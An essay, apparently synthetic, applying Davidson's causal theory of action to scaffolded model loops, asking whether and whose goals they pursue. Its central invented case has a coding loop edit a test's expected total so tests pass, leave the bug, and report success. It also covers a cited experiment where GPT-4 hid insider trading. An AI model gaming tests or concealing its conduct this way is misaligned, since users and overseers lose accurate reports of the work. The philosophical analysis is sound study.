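# When a scaffolded AI model loop counts as an agent acting on its own goals

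## What a model loop does, and what it is to act for a reason

A scaffolded model loop is a program that repeatedly calls a language model, carries out the operations specified in the model's output, and feeds the results back in. The model is a trained network that takes text and outputs probabilities for the next piece of text. The scaffold, or harness, is the ordinary program around the model. It builds the model's input, runs its tool calls, keeps its memory and determines when to call it again. A tool call is text from the model that the scaffold carries out as an operation, such as editing a file or sending a message. Software companies sell these loops as "agents", many of which write and repair programs.

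Philosophers use the word "agent" more strictly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* entry describes a standard conception on which an agent is a being with the capacity to act, and action depends on intentional action. A fire that burns a log does not act in this sense. It is an open question whether a model loop does. In the most minimal sense, a goal is a state of affairs that a system's behaviour is organised to bring about, though what more a goal requires is disputed. It is also an open question whose goal a loop's behaviour is organised to achieve. The goal might belong to the model, a character the model plays, the model and scaffold together, or the people who wrote the instructions and the program.

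The usual starting point is the causal theory of action, which holds that behaviour is intentional action when mental states that rationalise it also cause it in the right way. Applying the theory to a model loop requires some knowledge of what causes what inside the loop.

### One turn of a loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The scaffold first assembles the prompt as a list of items. Each item has a role (system, developer, user or assistant, from highest rank to lowest) that sets how much weight its content should carry. The list holds general instructions, definitions of the available tools, a note on which folders the model's commands may change, any standing instructions from the user's files, the current working folder and, last, the user's message. Software converts this text into tokens (integers that stand for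 pieces of text), the model generates more tokens, and the software converts those back into text.

That text contains either a final message to the user or a tool call, such as a command that lists the files in a folder. If there is a tool call, the scaffold runs it, appends the output to the prompt and calls the model again. This repeats until the model produces a message with no tool call. Control then returns to the user.

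OpenAI counts everything from the user's message to the final answer as one turn. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, counts each pass through the cycle as a turn, and this smaller unit is more useful for asking what caused what. Its developer documentation gives the example of a request to fix a program file's failing tests, which takes four turns. In the first, Claude requests the test command, and the output shows three failures. In the second, it reads the file and its tests. In the third, it edits the file and runs the tests again, and they pass. In the fourth, it produces only text, so the loop ends.

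Codex sends the whole history with every call, because OpenAI designed the requests to be stateless so that the server need not keep the conversation between calls. The history includes the model's earlier reasoning, partly in encrypted form. Anything that persists from turn to turn, including an intention to finish a job, must therefore be carried in material that the scaffold resends. The history can't grow indefinitely, because each model has a limit on the tokens it can handle in one call. Near that limit, the scaffold replaces older material with a summary, and Anthropic warns that specific instructions from early in the conversation may not survive. A goal that a user states only in the first message can in principle be lost while the run continues. Anthropic's remedy is to keep lasting rules in a file that the scaffold inserts into every request.

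A run can end in several ways. Anthropic's *Loop engineering* defines loops as agents that repeat cycles of work until they meet a stop condition, and in the simplest kind Claude stops when it judges the task complete. Developers can also cap the number of turns or the money spent; a cap of two turns would have stopped the four-turn example before the edit. The `/goal` command in Anthropic's coding agent moves the decision to stop outside the ordinary cycle. The user states a condition, and after each turn a model checks whether it holds. If it does not, Claude starts another turn instead of handing control back. The goal clears when the condition holds, when the checking model judges it impossible to satisfy, or when a turn fails on an error that the user has to fix.

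Several parties therefore shape a run. The model's developer trains it, and OpenAI's servers also supply the system message and set the order of the first items in the prompt. The scaffold's developer writes the default instructions, the basic tools and the logic of the loop. A company that deploys a loop with Anthropic's software kit chooses the model, the tools that may run without approval, the tools that may never run, and the limits on turns and spending. It can also install hooks, which are its own code for altering or blocking a tool call before it runs. If a call is blocked, the model receives a rejection message instead of a result, and Anthropic reports that Claude then typically tries a different approach or says that it could not proceed. The user writes the request, may add standing instructions and more tools, and may have to approve individual operations.

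A Codex user can use a settings file to replace the default instructions and insert text under the "developer" role, so the label on a piece of the prompt is not proof of who wrote it.

Because the scaffold controls what reaches the model and what effects the model's text has, a loop can behave very differently from the model alone. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026), in *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, argue that a model's answers about hypothetical scenarios are unlikely to represent how an agent built on that model behaves. A questionnaire gives the model a short description and a few fixed answers, while an agent receives long, messy streams of information and has many possible operations. They concede that their evidence is preliminary. But if they are right, we cannot learn what a loop is trying to achieve by asking the bare model what it would do.

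### An invented case: the edited test

In an invented case, a company gives its programmers a coding loop. One programmer, the user, reports that discounted invoices come out a cent too high and asks the loop to fix the bug. In its prompt, the company tells the model to make all tests pass. Tests are small programs that run the software on set inputs and compare the results with the expected ones. After each turn, the scaffold runs the tests and calls the model again if any fail.

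Over several turns the model's tool calls change the invoice code, and one test keeps failing. Then a tool call opens the test file and changes the expected total to the wrong total the code produces. All tests now pass, although the invoices are still a cent too high, and the scaffold stops. The last message to the user is a report that all tests pass.

| Candidate goal | Whose it would be | Does editing the test achieve it? |
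|---|---|---|
| Correct invoices | The user's | No |
| Working software, with passing tests as the sign of it | The company's | Only the sign |
| A test run without failures | The model and scaffold's together | Yes |
| Whatever training rewarded, such as passing tests by any means | The model's | Yes, if training did reward that |
| Finishing the job, or seeming to | That of a programmer character the model plays | Depends on the character |

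The user's wish for correct invoices started the run, but the edit does nothing to fulfill it. The edit does fit the goal of a clean test run, which comes visibly from the company's prompt and the scaffold's stopping rule. A goal from training would also fit, as would the goal of a character who cuts corners. Each of these attributions has defenders. Deciding between them requires something besides fit, which the causal theory of action tries to provide.

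### The reason one has and the reason one acts on

The American philosopher Donald Davidson gave the theory its modern form in an essay of 1963, "Actions, Reasons, and Causes", and followed it in 1971 with "Agency". Davidson (2001), in *Essays on Actions and Events*, reprints both. A reason explains an action, on this account, by showing what it was about the action that appealed to the agent. Behind every such explanation there is what Davidson calls a primary reason, which has two parts:

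- a pro attitude of the agent towards actions that have a certain property;
- a belief of the agent that this action, under a particular description, has that property.

"Desire" is the usual shorthand for the first part, though Davidson's term is much broader and includes urges, moral views, social conventions and passing fancies. The attitude need not amount to approval. Someone may have a lifelong urge to drink a can of paint without ever believing it worth doing, even when they give in. So the theory does not require deep or settled values.

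In *Intention*, a chapter on Davidson's account, Ferrero stresses that the desire in a primary reason is for a kind of action, and only the belief refers to the particular thing done. For the edited test, a primary reason would consist of a desire for actions that lead to a clean test run and a belief that changing the expected total in this file is such an action.

One of Davidson's two claims about primary reasons is that they rationalise actions. The desire and the belief provide the premises of a short argument: any act that leads to a clean test run has something to be said for it; this edit will lead to one; so this edit has something to be said for it. Davidson admits that this justification is anaemic, since it shows only that the act had some appeal from the agent's point of view.

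The other claim is that the primary reason causes the action. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action* entry illustrates the need for this claim with Larry, who goes to Gus the Barber. Larry wants a haircut and believes he can get one there. He also wants a bottle of cream soda and believes that Gus sells it. Either pair of desire and belief makes sense of the trip, so Larry has two reasons to go, but he goes only for the haircut. Davidson explains this by saying that only the desire for a haircut and its matching belief cause him to go.

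Philosophers influenced by Wittgenstein had denied that reasons could be causes. A. I. Melden argued that causes and effects must be logically independent, whereas a desire and the action it explains are not, because nobody counts as intentionally signalling a turn without wanting or intending to signal. The reply is that the logical connection is between descriptions of the events. A burn counts as sunburn only if the sun caused it, but the exposure and the burn are still separate events, and the exposure caused the burn. I think most readers would agree that this refutes Melden's argument, but it does not by itself prove the causal view.

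Those who reject the causal view must still explain the difference between Larry's two reasons. One answer appeals to what a person would have done in different circumstances. Suppose Mary eats asparagus, which is both delicious and healthy. If she would have eaten it even if it weren't delicious, but not if it weren't healthy, then health was her reason. Defenders of this answer hold that such facts depend on the purposive structure of action and don't require underlying mental causes. The two camps will usually identify the same reason but disagree about what makes it the right one.

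The same difficulty arises for the edited test. Suppose the loop's last message had added that the old expected total was out of date. That would supply a second primary reason, a desire for accurate tests and a belief that this one was wrong, which would rationalise the edit just as well as the desire for a clean run. But this reason might have played no part in causing the edit, just as the cream soda played no part in causing Larry's trip. A plausible explanation in the loop's own text shows that a reason was available, but under the causal theory we also need evidence that the reason helped cause the edit. Even that is not quite enough, because a reason can cause matching behaviour in the wrong way, through what philosophers call a deviant causal chain.

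Davidson later revised the theory in a way that matters for long runs. The 1963 essay treats talk of an intention as a way of redescribing an action by its reason, and denies that it names a separate mental state. By 1978 Davidson had come to think that intentions are states in their own right. Michael Bratman went further, arguing that people who want clean teeth and believe this takes a dentist still won't go to one until they intend to. Intentions settle what to do and coordinate later steps. Codex includes a tool the model uses to write and update a plan, so a loop has at least something that could play the role of an intention. Whether the plan's text guides the later turns or only accompanies them is again a causal question.

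### One event, several descriptions

In Davidson's best-known example, a person comes home and flips a switch, which turns on the light, illuminates the room and, unknown to the person, alerts a prowler. Davidson counts this as one action with four descriptions. It is intentional under "flipping the switch" and "turning on the light", but unintentional under "alerting the prowler", because the person's primary reason for acting did not involve a prowler. An action is therefore intentional only under a particular description.

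This means a person is the agent of an event if they did it intentionally under at least one description. Davidson applies this test of agency to spilt coffee. Someone who deliberately empties a cup, believing it holds tea, spills the coffee unintentionally, but the spilling is still their action because they emptied the cup intentionally. It would not be their action if someone else had jogged their hand.

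The edit in the invented case can also be described in many ways, such as changing a number in a file, getting the last test to pass, leaving the bug in place, or misleading the user. If the loop, or some part of it, has the desire for a clean test run, then the edit is intentional under the first two descriptions. That desire alone does not make the same edit intentional under "misleading the user", which would require a primary reason that involves misleading the user.

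A side effect that the agent foresees but does not aim at is a middle case, which Ferrero finds that Davidson does not explicitly address. Suppose an electrician flips a switch only to test a circuit, foresees that the room will light up, and does not care. It is unclear whether the electrician lights the room intentionally. There would be much the same doubt about the edit if the model's reasoning had included the fact that the invoices would stay wrong. People who call such an edit deceptive and people who call it a clumsy shortcut may agree about everything that happened but disagree about which descriptions of it the goal covers.

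When a person does one thing intentionally, its effects count as further things the person did. Joel Feinberg named this the accordion effect. If flipping a switch alerts a burglar, the person who flipped it has also alerted the burglar. Davidson limits the effect to agents. A ball can break a window, but that is short for saying that the ball's motion caused the breakage. If nothing in a model loop acts intentionally under any description, then "the agent left the invoices wrong" is true only in the way that "the ball broke the window" is true, and any action belongs to the people around the loop.

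### Basic actions

The accordion effect has to start from a basic action, which Davidson calls a primitive one. This is something an agent does without doing it by means of something else. In Davidson's example, a queen kills a king by pouring poison into his ear, and pours the poison by moving her hand. Moving her hand is the primitive action because she doesn't do it by performing a further action. She also brings about muscle contractions and events in her brain, but on Davidson's view, bringing those about is the same action as moving her hand. The killing is also the same action, described in terms of one of its effects. Davidson concludes that "we never do more than move our bodies ..."

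Michael Thompson does not accept that there are basic actions. He points out that someone who pushes a stone across a yard on purpose also pushes it halfway on purpose, and a quarter of the way, and so on without end, so there is always a further action by which the agent did it. This argument may be weaker when applied to a model's output, which comes in separate tokens.

Which action in a loop is basic depends on who the agent is. If the agent is the model, its only basic action seems to be producing text. In that case, the model edits the file by producing a tool call, which the scaffold carries out. If the agent is the model and scaffold together, running the edit could be basic, and the text passing between them would resemble the signals between a person's brain and hand. If the only agents are people, the loop's operations are effects of what those people did, and their basic actions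 were the keystrokes with which they wrote the prompt and started the run.

### Whether a machine can have goals at all

The causal theory assumes that the agent has desires and beliefs, which is disputed in the case of machines. Interpretationism, usually associated with Daniel Dennett, is the view that a system has beliefs and desires if ascribing them explains and predicts its behaviour well. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young adopt a definition of this kind, on which an AI system has a goal if attributing that goal is useful for predicting how it tends to behave. By this standard, the loop in the invented case wants the tests to pass if that description helps predict its next tool calls. Realists about inner representations, who include most defenders of the causal theory, require the system to have internal states with the right content, which useful predictions do not guarantee. People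 readily see desires in the movements of animated shapes, and Kim Sterelny argues that an explanation by desire can sometimes be replaced by an equally good one that appeals to a drive, a simpler mechanism that represents nothing. Davidson held that beliefs and desires require linguistic competence, which he thought only human beings had. This requirement is harder to apply to a machine that produces fluent text, since fluency may not be the competence Davidson had in mind.

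The two positions also call for different evidence. "It wants the tests to pass" and "it wants the user to be satisfied" may predict the same tool calls in every run so far. An interpretationist can separate these descriptions only by finding runs in which they predict different behaviour, and if there are none, may conclude that there is no further fact about which is true. A realist will say that one could still be true and the other false, and will want to look inside the network.

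## Causal chains that go wrong, and their counterparts in a loop

A realist who looked inside the network and found a goal of getting a clean test run still wouldn't know whether editing the test was an intentional action, because the goal might have caused the edit in the wrong way. Davidson raised this problem against his own theory in 1973, with two examples that philosophers still use.

### Where a chain can go wrong

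A climber is holding another man on a rope. He wants to be rid of the weight and danger, and he knows that loosening his hold would rid him of both. The thought unnerves him so much that his grip fails and the other man falls. The climber had a primary reason for letting go, and it caused his hand to open, but he did not let go intentionally. Philosophers call this primary (or basic) deviance, meaning that the causal chain goes wrong between the mental states and the basic action, so no basic action takes place.

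In another case, a man shoots at an enemy and misses badly, but the shot stampedes a herd of wild pigs, which trample the enemy to death. The man wanted this death and his shot caused it, but few people would say that he killed his enemy intentionally. This is secondary deviance, in which the basic action goes as it should and the causal chain goes wrong afterwards. Roderick Chisholm gave a similar example, in which a nephew intends to kill his uncle for the inheritance. While driving to the uncle's house, he accidentally runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be his uncle.

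The shooter and the nephew both did something intentionally, and by the accordion effect they also brought about the deaths. The climber's slip is not an action of his under any description. Keil points out in *What Do Deviant Causal Chains Deviate From?* that the boundary of the body does not separate the two kinds of deviance, since a chain can fail inside the body after the basic action has begun. So we can't assume that a fault in the model is primary and a fault in the scaffold secondary, because that depends on which of the things the loop does is basic.

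### The proposed repairs

Davidson required only that the reason cause the action "in the right way". The philosopher John Bishop stated that any condition specifying the right way must not rely on unexplained notions of control or of what agents do, because the causal theory is supposed to explain what it is for an agent to do something.

Myles Brand and Alfred Mele tried to rule out cases like the climber's, in which nervousness comes between the mental state and the movement. On Brand's version, the mental state must be the proximate cause, with nothing between it and the start of the bodily process. This excludes the climber but not the pigs, which arrive long after that process has begun. Keil thinks it also excludes too much. There is normally some gap between a mental event and an intentional movement, so Brand needs to specify what must not happen in the gap. Bishop doubts that the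 idea of a proximate cause makes sense, since there may be no cause right next to an effect, just as there is no point right next to another point on a line. The same worry applies to a model, which computes each token through many successive layers, because someone would have to specify which of those steps belong to the normal route and which are the equivalent of the climber's nerves.

Christopher Peacocke and Bishop looked instead at sensitivity, the condition that the agent's behaviour would have differed in a matching way if the content of the goal had differed. The climber fails this condition because his nerves would have opened his grip just the same if he had intended to let go with one hand or let the rope out slowly. Some versions also require sensitivity to circumstances. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the climber would not have changed his behaviour if he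 had realised that a safety latch was fastened to his hips.

Markus Schlosser proposed that an intention must cause the movement in virtue of its content, and that a state of nervousness breaks this link. Di Nucci (2013), in *Action, Deviance, and Guidance*, replies that the climber's nerves do depend on the content. An intention to have a drink after the climb would not have unnerved him, and might have calmed him. This seems right, but it shows only that some dependence on content is easy to achieve, not how much is enough. A defender of sensitivity can require a closer match between content and movement, since any equally dreadful thought would have opened the climber's hand, whatever action the thought was about.

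Harry Frankfurt suggested in 1978 looking at what happens during the behaviour, not at what came before it. On this account, behaviour is purposive if some mechanism is ready to compensate for forces that would push it off course, and it is an action if the agent is the one guiding it. The agent can guide it without intervening. A driver coasting downhill, content with the car's speed and direction, may never touch the wheel, but still guides the car because they are ready and able to correct it. The climber was not guiding his hand in this way, and nobody was guiding the pigs.

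Theories that require guidance have trouble with fast actions. A marksman can do nothing about a bullet once it has left the gun, but still kills intentionally. Keil makes this point against John Searle's similar demand that an intention stay effective throughout the act. Philosophers also disagree about whether guidance repairs the causal theory or replaces it. Kieran Setiya keeps the mental cause and adds that the desire must continue to guide behaviour towards its object. Di Nucci drops the requirement of a matching mental cause. When Mele objects that the coasting driver must have some desire or intention about the car's motion, Di Nucci answers that an intention to get home is enough, provided the driver doesn't intend not to coast. If Di Nucci is right, we could find guidance in a loop without finding a separate inner state for every step.

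The usual remedy for the pigs and the nephew is to require that the end come about in the way the agent planned. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Agency* describes such agents as bringing about the intended end, but not in the way planned. This requirement helps little with the climber, because hardly anyone plans how their fingers will loosen. It also leads to a regress. Suppose the shooter planned to kill by hitting the chest. The bullet hits the chest and is stopped by a protective vest, but the victim falls on a knife and dies. We could add to the plan that the bullet itself must kill the victim, but then we could invent another accident, and the plan would soon be more detailed than any real person's.

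Even a perfect match with the plan does not make an action intentional. In one of Di Nucci's cases, Ian plans the exact path of a bullet into Jen's forehead, and the bullet follows it only because an invisible superhero catches the bad shot halfway and steers it there. An action can also be intentional without matching the plan. Pears, in *The Appropiate Causation of Intentional Basic Actions*, describes a field gun whose shells drift to the right and whose gunsight compensates for the drift. A gunner who doesn't know this believes that the gun points straight at the target and that the shell flies straight. Both beliefs are false, but the gunner still hits the target intentionally because the method is reliable. Pears contrasts this with a rifleman who aims too far left and hits the target only because of an unexpected crosswind. Two errors cancel out in that case too, but we would want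 to add that the rifleman was lucky.

In *The Contours of Control*, Shepherd bases a definition of non-deviance on reliability. Frankie, a hopeless batter, shuts his eyes, swings wildly and hits the home run he intended. He lacks the ability to do it again if the ball comes a little faster or higher. Shepherd measures an agent's control by their success rate across a large and well-chosen set of such variations. A result is non-deviant if such success is within the agent's normal range and comes about through the causal pathways that normally produce it.

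This idea suits loops, because developers can run a loop hundreds of times with small changes. Shepherd holds that deviant routes do not, in general, tend to succeed. But if a climber's murderous thoughts always made him drop his partner, the route from intention to result would be dependable, and he would still not be letting go on purpose. This weakness in the idea matters more for programs than for people, because a fault in a program can easily be that regular.

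### The case against any repair

Davidson did not expect anyone to complete the clause. Conditions strict enough to exclude every wrong chain would amount to a law that whenever they hold, there is an intentional action of a given type. He held that no strict laws connect mental states with behaviour, because we ascribe beliefs and desires as parts of a whole pattern and by standards of what is reasonable. He called the mention of causes "a cloak for ignorance" because we mention them where we lack such laws.

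Keil defends this pessimism by arguing that the world contains more detail than any plan does. Just as Flaubert's novel leaves open whether Emma Bovary has a mole on her right shoulder, an intention leaves open most of how it will be fulfilled. The shooter never thought about pigs, so the pigs contradict nothing in the plan. Only afterwards can the shooter specify the intention further and say, "I didn't mean to do it like that." On Keil's view, a deviant chain doesn't fit this later specification. This is a problem for the causal theory, since a later judgement can't be part of what caused the act.

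To check such judgements, Keil borrows Christoph Lumer's test of whether the agent would have acted in the same way if they had known about the complication. If a goalkeeper slightly deflects a shot on its way into the net, the footballer still scored intentionally, because they would have kicked the ball the same way had they known about the deflection.

Di Nucci goes further and recommends abandoning the causal theory. He argues that deviant cases trouble us because the agent lacks control, so control must be necessary for action, and a theory that mentions only mental causes leaves it out. This argument does less damage to causal theories that already include guidance, but their defenders must still explain guidance without assuming agency.

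Everybody in the debate agrees about the climber and the pigs, and sensitivity and guidance help to locate what went wrong in each. They can serve as tests for a loop even if they don't add up to a complete definition, and the pessimists may well be right that none is available. Keil's appeal to the agent's later testimony is harder to transfer, because a model's comment on an earlier turn is just more output, and its sincerity is part of what is in dispute. Lumer's question is easier to put to a loop than to a person, because a developer can start the run again with the complication described in the prompt.

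### A second agent in the chain

Peacocke imagined a neurophysiologist who reads intentions from a patient's brain and stimulates the patient's nerves to produce the intended movements. This meets the sensitivity condition, since a different intention would have led to a different movement. But most philosophers deny that the patient acts. Bishop coined the word "heteromesial" for chains like this one, in which one agent's intention leads to matching behaviour through another agent's intentional action.

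In ordinary delegation, someone who asks a friend to close a window has already performed a basic action, the asking, before the friend performs another. The neurophysiologist, by contrast, acts within what was supposed to be the patient's own basic action.

Peacocke's remedy was to rule that the chain must not run through another person's intentions. Bishop objected with the case of an assistant whose job is to hold together the wires that connect a patient's nerves. The chain runs through the assistant's intentional holding, but the patient moves intentionally, with the assistant doing the work of a nerve. Brand accepted the strict rule and took all such chains to undermine agency. Bishop wanted to separate the two cases, and thought that the difference lay in where information about the movement goes. On the resulting account, an agent M performs the basic intentional action of doing A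 if and only if:

- M has a basic intention to do A;
- this intention causes M to produce behaviour of the kind that doing A involves;
- the causal mechanism satisfies the sensitivity condition;
- if the mechanism involves feedback, the signal returns to M's central mental processes, if to anyone's.

A person reaching for a cup keeps correcting their arm's movement based on its position. When the assistant holds the wires, information about the arm's position still reaches the patient's brain. In Peacocke's case, it goes to the neurophysiologist, who makes the corrections. Bishop called the requirement that this feedback reach the agent the "Final Breakthrough".

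Jesús Aguilar argues in *Agential Systems and Basic Causal Deviance* that the breakthrough fails. Suppose the neurophysiologist also passes the information about the movement back to the patient's brain. Now both brains receive it, so the destination of the feedback no longer distinguishes this case from the assistant's. Bishop has no good reason to deny that a second person can relay feedback, since he already allows the assistant to carry signals from brain to limb.

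Aguilar's other counterexample involves only one agent. An arrangement of mirrors and fake images gives someone false visual information about their own body. They use it to try to control a movement, and by accident the movement comes out as intended. The intention caused the movement, the mechanism was sensitive, and feedback reached the person's own brain, but the visual information guiding them was false. Bishop could require that the information come from the movement itself, but information can also travel from its source by a deviant route, which is a familiar problem in the theory of knowledge. Aguilar adds that Bishop never settled whether the intention that starts a movement is the same one that keeps it on course.

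*Direct Manipulation Undermines Intentional Agency (Not Just Free Agency)* (Buckareff, 2025) extends the problem to machines while answering Derk Pereboom's manipulation argument about free will. Suppose a surgeon secretly implants a device that carries out a person's intentions only when those intentions agree with the surgeon's. Although the device is not an agent, Buckareff holds that it undermines the person's agency because it implements its designer's intentions by proxy.

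A reliable prosthesis that replaces damaged nerve tissue does no such harm. It performs its function within the person whatever the person intends. Human helpers who had pledged to carry out whatever the person wanted would resemble the prosthesis, though Buckareff thinks they would share responsibility for the result. The chain can be deviant even if the two parties don't want exactly the same thing. Suppose Maria intends to give to Oxfam, and a neuroscientist, Mary, makes sure that Maria gives to some famine relief organisation. Maria's gift to Oxfam satisfies both of them, but Mary guided it. For Buckareff, exercising agency requires the agent herself to guide the process all the way to the end.

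### Constructed counterparts in a loop

The cases below are hypothetical variations on the invented coding loop, in which a programmer wants correct invoices and the company prompts the model to make the tests pass. For now, we assume that something in the model functions as a goal and that the model's basic action is producing text.

The company's prompt forbids changing the expected total in the test file. The model writes in its reasoning that changing the total would give a clean run but is not allowed, and its next tool call changes the total. Suppose the goal of a clean run led to that sentence, but the sentence made the edit more likely only because it put the file's name and the operation into the text that the model continues. The case then includes a goal, a belief about how to achieve it, and behaviour that matches both, but the goal leads to the edit in a way that resembles how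 the climber's desire made him so nervous that he lost his grip.

Changing which file the prohibition names is too crude a test of sensitivity for this case. The loop would have edited whichever file was named, so its behaviour does vary with what the text is about. A better test keeps the words but changes their role, so that the text forbids the edit, recommends it or mentions it as something another company once did. If the edit is equally likely in all three cases, the behaviour depends on the words rather than the goal. Blocking the edit with a hook would test for guidance. A loop with the goal of getting a clean run should then try another way to get one, such as skipping the test, while a loop that is only echoing the words should not.

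If the loop fails both tests, this is primary deviance and the model did not make the edit intentionally, even if the effect appears in nine runs out of ten. Without the goal of a clean run, the edit would match nobody's goal, so it would be an accident rather than a deviant chain.

**A lucky parsing fault.** The model writes a tool call that would correct the rounding in the invoice code. Because of a stray quotation mark, the scaffold's parser, which turns the model's text into an operation, misreads the call, and the scaffold changes a shared currency setting instead. By luck, the new setting also removes the extra cent. The invoices are now correct, as intended, and the goal caused this result.

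If the quotation mark would have had the same effect whatever correction the call contained, the result was not sensitive to the goal. The next turn determines whether there was guidance. If the loop stops after this call, the model wrote the call intentionally but fixed the invoices only by luck, like the man whose shot stampeded the pigs. But if the model's next calls inspect the change and keep it for good reason, the accident becomes part of the plan. Keil does not count a chain as deviant when the agent takes up an interruption in this way.

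Some hidden corrections are not faults. For example, a scaffold might fix the same formatting mistake in the model's calls every time, like the gunsight that compensates for drift. In both cases, the correction is reliable and not accidental.

**A scaffold that rewrites calls.** The contractor who built the scaffold earns a fee for every clean run, and adds a layer of code that checks each edit the model proposes. The layer passes on any edit that changes the expected total and replaces any other edit with one that does. In this run, the model happens to propose the same change to the expected total that the layer would have substituted, and the scaffold carries it out as written.

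This is a software version of Buckareff's device. The edit matches the model's call, but it would have been the same whatever the model had called for, so it isn't sensitive to the call. The contractor uses the layer to guide the result, so on Buckareff's account the edit is the contractor's action and not the model's, although the model still produced the text. Di Nucci might disagree. If the superhero stands ready to steer Ian's bullet but doesn't need to, Di Nucci is willing to say that Ian and the superhero both guide it and both kill Jen. By that reasoning, the edit would be the action of both the model and the contractor.

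Ordinary permission rules also let a call through only when it suits the company, but it would be odd to conclude that no approved call is ever the loop's own action. Unlike the contractor's layer, a filter that can only refuse calls does not determine the result. What happens still depends on which permitted call the model writes, and the model can try something else after a refusal. This difference is a matter of degree, however. If a filter refuses everything except one edit and the scaffold keeps calling the model until that edit arrives, the filter guarantees a result almost as surely as the contractor's layer does. At the other extreme, a scaffold that runs every call as written is like the assistant who holds the wires.

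**Summarised results.** Suppose the scaffold uses another model to shorten long test output before the main model receives it. Bishop's condition concerns where the feedback goes, and here it goes to the summarising model first. If the summaries are faithful, this should not matter because, as Aguilar argues, a relay on the way back is no worse than a relay on the way out. A different test result would then produce a different summary and a different next call, so the main model would still provide guidance.

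Suppose the summarising model invents its results, and the main model, correcting for failures that never happened, happens to make the right repair. This parallels the case of the mirrors and fake images. Each operation is sensitive to the call that produced it, and a signal comes back, so Bishop's conditions are met. But the signal does not depend on the state of the files, so nothing guided the run to its result. The model made each edit intentionally but repaired the invoices by accident. The strengthened condition that Bishop left out would fix this by requiring feedback to come from the thing the agent is trying to change. A developer can check whether it does by altering the files and seeing whether the summary changes.

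A scaffold may also summarise the instructions when a run grows long. Aguilar's question about whether the same intention starts and sustains an action then matters in practice. If the summary changes "correct the invoices" to "get the tests to pass", the model may guide the later turns well, but towards a different goal from the one that started the run.

### Which of a loop's doings is basic

These verdicts assumed that the model's basic action is producing text. Pears gives reasons to think that which actions are basic can change. An experienced typist types the letter S with the second finger of the left hand but may not know which finger did it. The typist specifically intends to type an S, and moves the finger only with the general intention of making whatever movement will do that. If people always perform their basic actions with a specific intention, this typist's basic action is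 typing the letter, even though that involves a machine outside the body. For a beginner who still has to think about fingers, the basic action is moving the finger. Counting typing as a basic action conflicts with Davidson's view that we never do more than move our bodies.

The distinction also depends on what someone is trying to do. A person who buys matches from a vending machine intends its hidden mechanism to work in whatever way will deliver the box, while a maintenance worker who opens the machine can intend each particular movement. Pears imagines a child whose motor nerves do not reach the muscles. A therapist wires the nerves to dials and teaches the child to send particular impulses on request. Sending an impulse could become a basic action for this child. If surgery then repaired the nerves, the child would at first treat their limbs as tools.

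A loop has three main candidates for the basic action: a single token, a tool call and a finished task. Most tokens in a tool call resemble the typist's finger movements, because if there is a goal, it concerns the call and not each token. The surrounding software also commonly draws each token at random from the model's probabilities, so chance would enter before the basic action was complete. A tool call that the scaffold carries out is a better candidate, because a model's written plan can specify a step such as "run the tests". A finished task could be basic for a loop only if the loop did not aim specifically at any of the steps, which is hard to maintain when it writes them down beforehand. For the user, though, the whole loop may be like the vending machine.

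The choice matters because primary deviance occurs before the basic action is complete and secondary deviance occurs after it. The table shows the result of each choice for the constructed cases.

| Constructed case | If a token is basic | If a tool call carried out is basic | If the finished task is basic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden edit | Primary | Primary | A slip within the action if later turns would correct it; otherwise primary |
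| Lucky parsing fault | Secondary | Primary | Perhaps no deviance if the loop would have caught and repaired a failure; otherwise primary |
| Rewritten calls | Secondary, since the text came from the model but the edit did not | Primary, through a second agent | Primary, through a second agent |
| Invented test results | Secondary | Secondary | Primary |

The parsing fault is the clearest example. If the basic action is producing text, the model acted and then got lucky, as the shooter did, and the scaffold's faults affect what follows from the action. If the basic action is the operation that the scaffold carries out, the combined system tried to change one file and changed another. That is more like the climber's hand slipping, and the scaffold's faults affect whether there was an action at all. Two people could therefore agree on everything that happened in the run and still disagree about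 whether the edit was intentional, because one takes the agent to be the model and the other takes it to be the model and scaffold together.

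## The view that the goals belong to the people and the prompt

Perhaps neither the model nor the combined system is an agent. On this view, people wanted something, wrote it down and started a program, and any goal the run displays is theirs.

One argument for this view is that a loop produces nothing until someone makes a request. The scaffold has to resend the task with every call, and it calls the model again when a check fails. If a user replaces "make the tests pass" with "list the failing tests", the same model stops trying to make them pass. An employee given a new assignment still has a salary to earn and opinions about the job, which help to explain what they do in situations their instructions don't cover. For a loop, the instructions, the training and the program seem to explain everything without a further goal inside the model.

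### The script and its reader

Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, makes this argument about deception. He begins with a machine that has no goals. It prints one sentence about whether it will trade on insider information and another about whether it will admit this to the user, and each sentence has a blank that the machine fills by tossing a coin. One time in four, the result is an illegal trade and a plan to hide it. But nothing in the machine selected the concealment for its effect on anyone. Weighting the coins would make the concealment more frequent without making it deliberate. The deceptive structure came from the person who wrote the sentences and left the blanks.

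Shkolnikov lists what a researcher would have to rule out before concluding that a misleading output came from a deceptive model. The model may have ranked the true answer higher, and random token sampling may have produced the false one. If the model did favour the false answer, it may simply have been wrong. Even if it favoured the answer because it would mislead the reader, and his experiments found some dependence of this kind, the strategy may have come from somewhere other than the model, in which case the goal may not have been the model's own.

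Shkolnikov compares a model whose prompt or training data supplies a deceptive pattern to a person told to read a misleading script aloud when a particular situation arises. The listeners are deceived, but the reader did not devise the deception. He applies the same reasoning to roles. If a prompt casts the model as a trader who must preserve a position's gains, that aim belongs to the trader in the story. This holds even if the model infers moves that the prompt never mentioned, including concealment, because they suit the character.

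One of Shkolnikov's examples is a 2023 experiment in which Jérémy Scheurer and colleagues had GPT-4 play an investment manager. The model received an insider tip, traded on it and then hid it from its fictional manager, although nobody had told it to lie. Shkolnikov points out that the experimenters supplied the role and the objective, and that changing the general instructions substantially changed how likely the model was to make the trade. This is evidence that the prompt caused the behaviour, as the view predicts, but we would see the same dependence if the model had adopted the goal in the prompt as its own.

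Comparing the model to someone reading a script aloud works best when the reader adds nothing. A reader who invents new lies to answer the listeners' questions has begun to take part in the deception, even if someone else planned it. Models running in loops improvise a lot in this way.

### A problem of identification

Shkolnikov defines agency as behaviour driven by an objective that belongs to the system itself. Following Davidson, he requires that the objective help cause the behaviour, not merely make sense of it.

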